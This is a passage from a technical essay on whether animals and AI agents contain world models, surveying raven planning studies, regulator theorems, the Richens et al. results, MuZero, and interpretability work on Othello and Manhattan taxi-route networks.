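A similar dispute concerns ravens. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised birds on two tasks that ravens are not known to do in the wild. The birds learned to use a stone to get food out of an apparatus, and to trade a token for food with a person. Later, at a different location, they chose between the useful object and three useless ones, then had to wait 15 minutes before they could use the object.

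The ravens picked the token 143 times out of 144. When they had to wait 17 hours, they chose and used the right object in about 89% of tool trials and 96% of trading trials. In another experiment, they took the useful object nearly three-quarters of the time, even though the tray also held a less valuable piece of food they could eat at once.

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasized the first trials because a bird that chooses correctly the first time can't have learned to do so from earlier tests. All four birds in each task picked the useful object on their first trial.

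The birds had, however, already traded the token for food 35 times in training. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated what they could have learned from this, using two updates:

v ← v + α(u + w′ − v)

w ← w + α(u + w′ − w)

Here v is the value of an action towards an object, such as picking up the token, and w is the learned value of the object itself. u is the inborn value of whatever comes next, and w′ is its learned value. This is temporal-difference learning without a discount. Lind set α at 0.2 and valued the good food at 6 and the less valuable food at 2. If a token's learned value starts at zero, 35 successful trades raise it to about 5.98, ignoring Lind's small action costs. A raven with these values would usually choose the token over the food on the tray, even on its first trial and with nobody there to trade with.

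Lind's simulations reproduced much of the ravens' performance, including perfect or nearly perfect choices in a final experiment with no wait. The simulated birds did worse than real ravens in the tool task, and Lind suggests this may be because real ravens start with more experience. When Lind removed the learned value of objects and kept only the values of actions, the simulated birds increasingly took the less valuable food.

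This is a good reply to the argument from first trials, because the test was new to the birds but the token wasn't. The simulation tells us less about how the ravens kept the objects. Its actions include taking an object, using it and doing nothing, but real ravens also hid objects and fetched them later. Ravens regularly hide food, so an existing habit might explain the hiding, but the simulation doesn't test that. Lind also cites programs that beat people at Go and chess as evidence of what associative learning can do. Those programs also searched through future moves, so they are weak evidence of what learned values can do alone.

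Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Replying to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no built-in tendency to do so. Lind points out that learned values can produce behaviour that fits this definition. Ravens could then count as planners without imagining the trade. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) similarly acknowledges that apes that kept objects to trade later may have chosen them because those objects had often brought rewards before.

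In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) gave crows a choice of objects in which the right tool depended on the apparatus they had just seen. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They chose the tool that fitted the apparatus. A single learned value for each tool could not produce this, but a separate value for each pairing of tool and apparatus could. Lind suggests that future experiments stop giving rewards during the test, as in the lever experiments, so that animals can't learn the right answer as they go.

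### What choices can rule out

Revaluation tests are most useful for ruling out particular mechanisms. If an agent goes right at S after learning about the swap only from A and B, it is not relying on values stored for S before the swap and not updated by replay. It may still not be planning, because a trained policy takes its history as input. A network trained on thousands of mazes with occasional swaps could have learned the rule "if B last led to the bigger reward, go right", which would let it pass the test with its weights frozen.

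Failing the test doesn't show that an agent has no model, either. An agent that goes left after the swap might have learned that B now leads to C but not be using that knowledge when it chooses, like the umbrella agent that consulted its predictions only in the evening.

Testing an agent on more kinds of change makes it less likely that the agent relies on a memorised habit. But an agent that has seen where the corridors of a new maze lead might follow each corridor to its room and compare the rewards, or it might start from the best room and recall which corridor leads there. It would choose the same corridor either way, so we couldn't tell from its choice which method it used.

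## Theorems on whether a capable agent must contain a world model

Many different decision processes could produce the same choice in a maze. Researchers in control theory and AI have tried to narrow down the possibilities by proving what must be true of any agent that does well across a range of situations.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady against disturbances. One of their examples is a cow, which keeps its blood at a constant temperature. When icy air blows past it, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the cow produces extra heat before its blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby thought this was better than correcting an error after it happens. They thought they had proved that a brain can only regulate successfully and efficiently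 by forming models of its environment.

What they proved is more modest. Suppose that the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together fix an outcome z. The regulator's success depends on the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each event.

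The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All of its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it needs only one of them.

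Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule a model because it maps the system's events onto the regulator's actions, but the rule could map every event onto the same action. The agent that takes its umbrella every day always stays dry, so its outcomes have zero entropy, and no rule could be simpler. By this standard, its rule is a model of the weather. The outcome doesn't have to be good either, since in a town where it rained every day, an agent that never took an umbrella would get soaked every time and also count as a perfect regulator.

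Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggested that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any maths paper Wentworth had seen. Conant and Ashby concede that a needlessly complicated regulator could do just as well without being a model, so the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism* nevertheless accepts the conclusion in full, and counts a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature, but denies that such a model has to be anticipatory in Rosen's sense.

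Wentworth also offers a repair, which is to limit how much information can pass through the regulator. This limit can force an optimal regulator to build a real internal model of the system.

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle. Imagine a car's cruise control on a long hill. If it opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car has fallen below its target speed, the car must stay a little slow, because with no error there would be no extra throttle. The controller can do better by adding up the error over time:

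du/dt = k × error

Here u is the throttle setting and k is a positive constant. The setting keeps rising until the error reaches zero, and then stays constant. A constant slope doesn't change either, so this part of the controller behaves like the disturbance it cancels. To cancel a regular wave, a controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises the general principle that, under suitable conditions, perfect regulation requires the controller to embed a copy of whatever generates the disturbance. The classical proof covers linear systems whose rules don't change over time, and no equally complete version exists for nonlinear ones.

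The copy is a real part of the controller, unlike the umbrella agent's "model", but it models the disturbance. Like the squirrel's yearly clock, it tracks an external process without representing what different actions would lead to.

### Models that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change what it means to have a model and prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. A thermostat illustrates their approach. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off when the room reaches 21 °C and on when it drops to 19 °C. Once the thermostat is running, only four combinations of heating and temperature occur: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

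An observer can use this list to assign beliefs to the thermostat. Whenever the heating is on, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, so the observer can treat "on" as the belief that it is at 19 or 20. Similarly, "off" can be treated as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20, heated it for a minute and then learned that it had reached 21 would drop that belief and could adopt "20 or 21". Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always find such an interpretation for an agent that keeps itself and its environment within acceptable limits.

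The interpretation may be trivial. A doorstop works by staying in place, so an observer can credit it with the belief that the door is in one of the positions that count as open. But the doorstop has only one state, so this belief never changes. A detective ruling out suspects is at the other extreme, because the detective's beliefs depend on the clues. Most agents probably fall somewhere in between.

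Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that this generality makes the model belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The thermostat's beliefs cover only the present temperature, so the observer supplies the transition function and must already know how quickly the room heats up to check that those beliefs change correctly. This theorem therefore cannot show that an agent has an inspectable world model, because the method of reading the model also supplies its predictions.

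Ruffini takes the observer's choices out of the definition by using lengths of computer programs. The complexity K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with the regulator on than with it off, and Δ is the difference in bits. The regulator R contains a model of the world W if the two share information, in the sense that describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately:

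M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

Ruffini gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, and shows that once someone has observed the output x, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is limited:

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ)

C is a constant. If the regulator makes the output 100 bits simpler but shares only 90 bits with the world, the last two factors multiply to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Large successes by regulators that share little information with their worlds are therefore unlikely, though not impossible. No algorithm can calculate K exactly, so applying the result requires estimates. Shared information can also take any form. A controller tuned to one building shares information with it but may not be able to predict what would happen if someone opened a window.

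### Agents that accept many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrower definition of a world model, an approximation of the transition function. Its theorem has three groups of premises.

One assumption concerns the environment, which has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, with probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other.

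The agent must accept goals as input. A goal specifies what has to happen now, next or eventually, and it can chain several subgoals in order. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger. That goal has three subgoals, so its depth is 3. A goal can also join chains with "or", so that the robot may start with either room. The goal and the agent's history so far fully determine its next action.

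Finally, the agent has to be competent. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance, where d is the failure rate. If a perfect agent would succeed half the time and d is 0.04, this agent must succeed at least 48% of the time. The premises place no conditions on how the agent works or how it was trained.

From these premises, Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out the transition probabilities. They use goals that offer a choice between two incompatible outcomes. Imagine a robot in front of a sticky door that opens 30% of the time when the robot pushes it. The robot must do one of the following:

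- flash a green light, then push the closed door ten times, with the door opening at most k times; or
- flash a red light, then push the closed door ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. All it can do is pick the likelier outcome by flashing the right light at the start. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

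| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 3. From this switch alone, an outsider who knew nothing about the door could conclude that each push works with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes instead of ten, a switch at k = 30 would narrow the range to 0.296–0.306. The outsider can recover the whole transition function by repeating this for every state, action and possible next state.

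An imperfect robot may flash the wrong light when the two chances are close, so it may switch slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues show that if P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

For a transition with P = 0.5, this gives:

| Greatest depth, n | Error if d = 0.04 | Error if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
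| 10 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The first row is almost useless, since an error of 0.24 allows anything from 0.26 to 0.74. The depth also rises faster than the number of tries, because each push adds two subgoals, getting into position and getting the result. The light adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. But in the last row, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must still reflect the transition probabilities quite accurately if it keeps up that rate on goals with a thousand subgoals.

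The error can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. With P = 0.01, n = 50 and d = 0.04, it can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. A competent agent could therefore treat an accident that happens once in a hundred tries as impossible. This matters for recovering an agent's world model to check that its plans are safe, one of the uses Richens and colleagues suggest.

### A test with 20 states

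Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five different states. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. This table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

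| Depth of goals | 500 steps of experience | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's third premise. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities because the agents did well enough on average. This is useful because no real agent is likely to be competent at every goal.

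The agents in the experiment were model-based, and they planned with transition probabilities estimated from their experience. The method used only the agents' choices to recover a model that the designers had built into them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a world model emerges in agents trained without one.

This also helps explain why the errors stop shrinking at large depths. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give about 100 observations of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations leaves an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the lowest figure in the table, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents themselves.

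### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

The theorem depends on the agent planning more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, even perfect choices reveal nothing definite about any transition probability. Suppose a robot can open a door in one step by pushing or pulling, and it always pushes. Pushing might work 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or pushing 2% and pulling 1%. To choose well, the robot needs to know which action works more often, but not how often either one works.

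*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the premises. The agent may now choose at random, as many trained policies do, as long as its failure rate is below one half. Without that limit, it could flash red or green on a coin toss regardless of the goal, and nothing could be learned from its choices.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The robot might have to choose between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance that it stays shut for three pushes is 0.7³, or 34%, and for four pushes it is 24%. A perfect robot would therefore bet on the door staying shut when the alternative is three pushes, but on it opening when the alternative is four. Those two choices are enough to place the door's chance of opening on each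 push between about 0.28 and 0.32.

The other change is that the agent no longer has to see the true state. The theorem still holds if the agent sees only a blurred version of it, or nothing useful at all. Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. The agent needs to think only about its first action, when it picks the more likely outcome, and it might then achieve the goal without ever finding out that it had.

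The result also relies on goals that refer to the true states of the world. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Real robots have both poor sensors and deadlines, so the extension makes the theorem only slightly more applicable to them.

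### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study another kind of flexibility. Their agent keeps the same goal while its environment changes. It is told what has changed and must choose well without further training.

The umbrella agent fits their set-up, because its choice doesn't affect the weather. Suppose the sky is dark on 10% of days, and it rains on 70% of those days and never on others. It then rains on 7% of all days. As before, getting soaked scores −10 and carrying the umbrella scores −1, so the umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 10%.

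Now someone tells the agent that smoke from a fire will darken the sky every day this week. If darkness caused rain, the chance of rain would be 70% and the agent should take its umbrella. If rain clouds cause the darkness, the smoke makes no difference, the chance of rain is 7%, and the agent should leave the umbrella at home. Past records of skies and rain are the same in both cases. An agent that makes the right choice must therefore have information about what causes what, in addition to those records.

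To recover exact probabilities, Richens and Everitt use mixtures of changes. Suppose that someone tells the agent that there is a probability q that a cloud-seeding plane will make it rain today, and that otherwise the day will be ordinary. The chance of rain is then:

q + (1 − q) × 0.07

This passes 10% when q is about 0.032. An outsider who raises q until the agent takes its umbrella can work out that the agent's choices fit a 7% chance of rain on an ordinary day. Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments of this type, someone who sees an agent's best choices under every such change can recover the full network of causes behind its reward. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the recovered network is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causes.

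The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. It also excludes agents whose actions affect the variables that matter, such as chess players and robots. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this second restriction.

Adapting to changes takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals. If dark skies and rain always arrive in the same time step, an agent can predict them together and achieve every goal that involves them without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know which is the cause only when someone interferes with one of them.

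### What "contain" means

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and present this as an answer to Brooks's argument that a robot can use the world as its own model. Their theorem undermines one version of that argument, because training a policy directly doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works if the policy has to succeed at a wide enough range of long goals. The theorem doesn't apply to Brooks's own robots, which had a few fixed behaviours and didn't accept goals.

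The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy, as a mapping from histories and goals to actions, fixes the transition probabilities to within some error. Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. It also doesn't establish that the network stores the probabilities in one place, or in a form that someone could read from its activations. Zhu describes how a single network can both predict and act without separate models for each.

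A further reservation is that the goals amount to bets, such as on how often a door will open. An agent that can reliably make such a bet must obviously have information about the door, but whether an agent that is good at ordinary errands could also make these bets is an empirical question. Richens and colleagues give the more natural example of a robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If the robot attempts the repair, an observer learns that this is probably the more promising option, but not how likely either option is to work. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also reveal the probabilities, but they haven't yet identified which everyday tasks would.

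### Could a lookup table pass?

An agent could be just an enormous table in which each row lists a history, a goal and an action. The agent finds the row that matches its history and goal and takes the listed action, without ever predicting anything. But the theorem concerns only the mapping from histories and goals to actions, so if the table's actions are good enough, the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense.

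One reply is that no such table could exist, because there are too many goals. A tiny world with two states and two actions has four combinations of state and action. A basic goal pairs one of the 16 possible sets of these combinations with one of three time conditions (now, next or eventually), so there are 48 basic goals and 48², or 2,304, chains of two. An either-or goal can include any selection of these chains, so there are 2²³⁰⁴ goals of depth 2, a number with 694 digits. Many of these goals are equivalent, but the number grows so fast with depth that an agent able to pursue all of them would have to calculate its actions rather than look them up.

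The proof doesn't need the agent to be good at every goal, which weakens this reply. The world with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions to test. With 50 bets for each, a table of 100,000 rows would cover the choice of the first action. Another 400 rows could give the direction to move from any state towards any other. The whole table would fit easily on a phone, and an outsider could recover the transition probabilities from it by the same method as before.

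Any prediction or trial and error that produced the information in the table took place before the agent acted, as with the squirrel's inherited timing. The theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the world a capable policy must have, but it allows that information to be stored as ready-made responses.

The two agents differ in how much they have to update when the door changes. Suppose someone oils the sticky door so that it opens 60% of the time. An agent that calculates its bets from a stored probability only needs to change that number from 0.3 to 0.6. In the table, the switch from red to green for bets on 50 pushes has to move from k = 15 to k = 30, which means rewriting 15 rows, and every other goal that involves the door may need changes too. Before the door was oiled, both agents made the same choices, and an outsider would have recovered the same probability from each.

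### Specialists

These theorems don't apply to a hibernating squirrel, because nobody can give it a goal, such as being fat for one winter but thin for the next, or tell it that winter will come early, and see what it does. Its success at surviving the winter therefore gives no reason to think that it has a world model, though the theorems don't rule one out.

Many trained networks are specialists in the same sense. A chess network always has the goal of winning, so it doesn't meet Richens and colleagues' premises, however well it plays. A robot policy that follows spoken instructions comes closer, but nobody has shown that it stays competent over long chains of subgoals. Evidence that networks like these contain a world model has to come from looking inside them.

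## When a model inside a network is separable and inspectable

An engineer could both read the chance of getting soaked from the umbrella agent's table and change it. In many networks, an engineer can do only one of these.

Separability concerns how the parts of a policy fit together. Suppose that a model m takes a state and an action and gives a prediction, and that the rest of the policy, D, uses such predictions to choose:

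action = D(history, goal, m)

The model is separable if someone can remove m, or put a different model in its place, and leave D as it was.

Inspectability concerns reading. Let z be the network's internal activity when it has a certain state and action to work on. The model is inspectable if some function g turns z into a prediction that a person can understand:

g(z) = what the network predicts will follow

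The function g has to be simple, because a complicated one could work out the prediction for itself. Both properties come in degrees.

### MuZero's removable model

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has a model that its designers built in. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three connected networks in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of any hidden state and gives a probability for each action. By applying the second network repeatedly, MuZero can simulate a line of play without being given the rules. It runs 800 simulations before each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari video game, concentrating on promising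 actions. In Go, it slightly outperformed AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules.

Training adjusts the three networks together so that they predict rewards, values and the actions that the search favours. The hidden state need not resemble the board, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". If two rooms in a maze offered the same rewards for every sequence of actions, MuZero could use one hidden state for both. Its model therefore approximates the transition function only as far as it needs to for predicting rewards and choosing actions.

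The model is easy to remove, since the third network can choose an action directly from the first hidden state. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tried this on eight tasks, using a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100. Agents that searched during training but not in the final test had a median score of 90.3, while agents trained with only one step of look-ahead scored 46.7. Search therefore helped mostly by improving the policy during training, although two tasks, Go on a small board and swinging up a jointed pendulum, still depended strongly on search in the final test.

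Replacing the model is harder than removing it, because the other parts have adapted to MuZero's search. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents a perfect simulator and a search that tried every action in turn. Performance collapsed because the value estimates were poor for actions the policy would rarely take.

The learned model has a similar weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 80 agents trained on three tasks. The model's predictions got worse as a sequence of actions became less likely under the agent's own policy. When the agents searched without guidance from the policy or the value estimates, they had some success balancing a pole on a cart but failed completely in a lunar landing task and in the video game Breakout. With the usual guidance, searching during play helped substantially in all three tasks, more than Hamrick and colleagues'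 average would suggest, but He and colleagues note that some of the gain may come from the value estimates. The model would therefore be least reliable about unusual actions, which may be the ones that matter most in a safety check.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined MuZero's hidden states by adding a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the game. In Go and Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, the pictures were accurate for the present position and a few imagined moves, but were blurred by 20 moves ahead. The pictures were worse in three Atari games, and in Breakout the ball was missing even from the picture of the present screen. The decoder was trained together with MuZero and helped shape the hidden states, so an ordinary MuZero might be harder to read.

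A model can still be useful for choosing moves when its picture of the position is too blurred for a person to read. In one Gomoku search, the imagined game continued after Black had won, and White completed a row of five as well. The picture was blurred, but the predicted value still favoured Black. On average, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of the game.

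### A definition with conditions against trivial cases

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* sets out a formal definition of a world model, with a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. A camera turns the living room into an image, one part of the network turns the image into internal activity z, and the remaining part turns z into motor commands. A person looking at the room could mark the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains a world model, in this sense, if a simple function recovers the same mark from the activity:

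g(z) ≈ the robot's place on the floor plan

"Simple" could mean that g must be linear, so it can only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. A stricter limit would let g read only one neuron.

Some uninteresting networks would meet this definition. If the camera hung from the ceiling, its image would already be a kind of floor plan, and the network wouldn't have had to work anything out. A model therefore counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. For example, a linear function can read some geography from statistics on which words occur near each other, so finding the locations of cities in a language model's activations doesn't by itself show that the network worked them out.

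Another trivial case is a robot trained to announce its position, because the position would have to appear somewhere inside it. A model counts as "emergent" only if no simple function can read it from the output.

The network might also encode the position in activity that doesn't affect the motors. A model is "causal" if changing it changes some aspect of the output to match. For example, researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1.

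These conditions concern the network's internal activity. A program that predicted every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table would not meet them. A good enough table does contain a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns only choices.

The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. A vacuum cleaner that meets it represents where it is, but might not represent where it would be after rolling forward. A world model in the narrower sense has to do both. If T is the rule by which actions move the robot around the floor plan, a researcher can supply an action a and check whether the reading changes correctly:

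g(z after action a) ≈ T(g(z), a)

The researcher must do this before the camera shows the result, or the network could simply be reading its new position from the image.

### Why the reading method must be limited

Suppose an umbrella agent has only the dark-sky rule, but every photograph of the sky produces different activity in it. A powerful decoder could identify the photograph from that activity and output its own weather forecast. The forecast would come from the decoder rather than the agent, much as the knowledge of how fast a room warms came from the thermostat's observer.

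Changing the network's activity and observing the effect on its behavior might avoid this problem. In one common method, researchers propose an algorithm with named intermediate steps and train a function, called an alignment map, to locate each step in the network's activity. They then swap the activity for one step between two runs. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, they have evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

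Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that performs a task perfectly matches any algorithm for that task, which makes this evidence worthless. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the network's activity, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce new activity that makes the network do the same.

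Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can find such maps in practice. They fitted alignment maps to language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm for this task has an intermediate step that records the order of the names. With a complicated map, even models with random weights, which could not do the task, matched the algorithm perfectly. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

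The complicated maps failed when Sutter and colleagues fitted them on one set of names and tested them on another, so testing on new cases is a useful safeguard. Keeping the map simple is another, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple it should be. Networks seem to store some information in non-linear form, so a linear map could miss a model that is there.

### A readable board and narrow rules

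Othello-GPT, from 2022, is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any lines of opposing discs it traps, so a disc can change colour many times. Each list gives the square of each move but not the current colour of each disc.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* describes a fairly concise mapping from the network's activity to the state of the board. This meets the definition's main requirement, and the board probably isn't a trivial consequence of the input, since working out a disc's colour means combining many moves. But the paper also notes that closer investigations found a variety of brittle heuristics behind the network's predictions. An invented example is "a disc on the edge still has the colour of whoever played it", which is often right but fails whenever someone has flipped the disc.

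A network can contain both a readable board and a collection of narrow rules. The rules might fill in the board, each for certain positions, or they might suggest moves without using it. In either case, the board explains only part of the network's behaviour. It also shows only the present position, so reading it would not reveal whether the network evaluates future ones.

The training games also matter. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested one Othello network trained on synthetic games and another trained on championship games. By their measures, which use only the networks' outputs, the network trained on synthetic games recovered the true rules and the other did not. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so championship games may contain too little information about which moves are legal.

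### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, tested whether needing to predict is enough to make a system learn to do it. At each step, their agent received a real observation with probability p. Otherwise it received a substitute that a second network produced from the previous observation and the agent's action. The agent was not told which kind it received. Training adjusted both networks to increase the reward and never compared the substitutes with the real observations.

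In one task, agents had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there. They could still do this when they saw only 10% of the real observations, and succeeded about half the time with 5%. In a car-racing game, agents drove well with 70% of the frames hidden, and the second network produced plausible bends in the road ahead, some of which didn't exist.

Freeman and colleagues tested how much the second network had learned about the cart and pole by training new policies entirely inside it and then moving them to the real task. Some of these policies swung the pole up and balanced it for a while. The second networks that worked best for this training came from agents that had seen about 3–5% of the real observations. Agents that saw most of the observations had little need for predictions, and their second networks didn't learn to make useful ones.

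The predictions were also better for some parts of the task than for others. In one learned version of the world, the pole came to rest at a tilt. The agent needed accurate predictions for the swing but not near the top, where an occasional look at the real pole is enough to keep it balanced.

This predictor is separable by design, because the designers gave it its own inputs and outputs. It isn't always easy to inspect, even though its output has the same format as an observation. Freeman and colleagues showed this in a third task, in which the agent collected apples and avoided fires on a grid. They compared two designs for the predictor. One applied the same small calculation at every square and had about 1,200 parameters. A typical predictor with this design learned to shift the picture correctly when the agent moved down or right, but not in the other directions. The other design connected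 every input to every output and had about 10,650 parameters. Its outputs were uninterpretable as pictures of the grid, yet agents using it did almost as well. Their policies had presumably learned to use the outputs as a private code.

### The taxi network's map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns, such as north or south-west, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. The best network had trained on random walks through the streets, and 99% of its turns were legal.

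The network did worse on other tests. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, and it included streets that don't exist. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi off its chosen route three-quarters of the time. In another test, they compared pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. The network scored 100% for the next turn, but 50% for longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

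In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the same network's activity over many visits to each intersection, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space for that intersection. On new rides, they identified the current intersection by finding which intersection's average was closest to the current activity. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

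They then tested whether the network used these directions. Partway through a ride, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next turn would have reached the destination from the new intersection. It never made that turn without the change, and made it 8% of the time when they used the direction for a random intersection instead.

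The network also represented where turns lead. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, supplied a turn and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. The input never names the intersections along the way, so the network couldn't have copied the answer from it, which makes this result good evidence of a transition function.

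Why, then, does the network make illegal turns? The map has 4,516 intersections, but 90% of the variation among their directions fits into 244 dimensions. So many directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and a signal for one intersection partly activates others. On average, each direction is 48.1° from its nearest neighbour. If two directions of equal length are that far apart, a signal along one has this component along the other:

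cos 48.1° ≈ 0.67

The correct intersection still gives the strongest reading as long as its signal is strong. But in Vafa and colleagues' map-drawing test, destinations were typically 32 turns away, compared with 9 in training. Late in these long rides, the signal for the taxi's position weakened and noise grew, so a wrong intersection could give the strongest reading. The network took an illegal turn in 8.5% of the rides. Illegal turns would have been more common, but intersections represented by similar directions tend to have the same legal turns, so confusing them is often harmless.

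The failures in the test with pairs of routes have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs, of which 94 failed. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activity at the end of both routes. The errors came later, when long continuations took the network into unfamiliar conditions.

As a further check, they strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in the forced-detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for pairs of routes from 52% to 69%. These gains support the explanation, though the network still failed often in the last two tests. The network is an unreliable navigator, as Vafa and colleagues said, but they were wrong to infer from this that it had no coherent map.

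The map is inspectable, since a simple method reads it and the readings are accurate on new rides. It is much less separable. Researchers can change the taxi's position, but closing a street would require altering directions inside the network that overlap with those of other intersections and also promote legal turns. The map is also spread across layers, with position easiest to read at layer 18 of 48 and easiest to change at layer 11.

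### A list of capacities

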